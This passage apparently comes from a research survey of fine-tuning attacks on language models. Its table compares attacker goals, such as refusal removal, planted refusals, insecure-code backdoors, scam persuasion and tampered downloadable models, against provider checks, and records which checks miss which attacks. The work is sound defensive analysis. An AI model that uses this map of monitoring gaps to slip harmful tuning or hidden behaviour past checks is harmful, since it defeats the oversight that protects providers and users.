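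A monitor that looks for harmful text is of little use against planted refusals, insecure code or romance scams. A filter built for a specific purpose can work better. Gemini's filter, for example, was partly effective against recited books.

Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

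### Goals against checks

In the table, "measured" means researchers ran the check, or something close to it, against that goal, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the attack and the check work. The measured entries under "Comparison with the original" mostly come from researchers who already knew what to look for, so a provider without that knowledge would do worse.

| Goal | Screening the data | Refusal test | Comparison with the original | Monitoring in use |
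|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | Misses data that looks harmless (measured) | Notices open removal, misses most hidden versions (measured) | Catches about half of hidden attacks if the auditor also has the data (measured) | Probably notices harmful answers (inferred) |
| Unlocking one kind of harmful request | Notices openly harmful examples (inferred) | Notices only if it covers that kind (measured) | Notices if the tester scores each kind separately (measured) | Probably notices harmful answers (inferred) |
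| Training a model to be more capable in biology and cyberattack | Misses harmless lessons in a related skill (inferred) | Misses (inferred) | Notices if the tester removes refusals and measures ability (measured) | May notice a dangerous request but not the added skill (inferred) |
| Code assistants that suggest insecure code | General screening misses (measured); a code scanner should notice (inferred) | Mostly misses (inferred) | Notices on coding tasks that match the trigger (measured) | Harm filters miss; a code scanner should notice (inferred) |
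| Recovering copyrighted books from a model's memory | Misses training on out-of-copyright novels (inferred) | Misses (inferred) | Notices if the tester matches answers against the books (measured) | A recitation filter stops some passages (measured) |
| Persuasion, impersonation and scams | Misses (inferred) | Misses willingness to persuade (measured on an unaltered model) | Notices if the tester measures attempts to persuade (measured) | Misses romance scams (measured) |
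| Models trained to refuse or mislead on chosen subjects | Misses adverts and slanted opinions (measured) | Misses planted refusals (measured) | Notices if the tester guesses the right group or subject (measured) | Misses (inferred) |
| Tampered models passed to people who trust them | Unavailable to the downloader | Misses a planted false fact (inferred) | Shows that the files differ but not what the change does (inferred) | Unavailable on a private computer |
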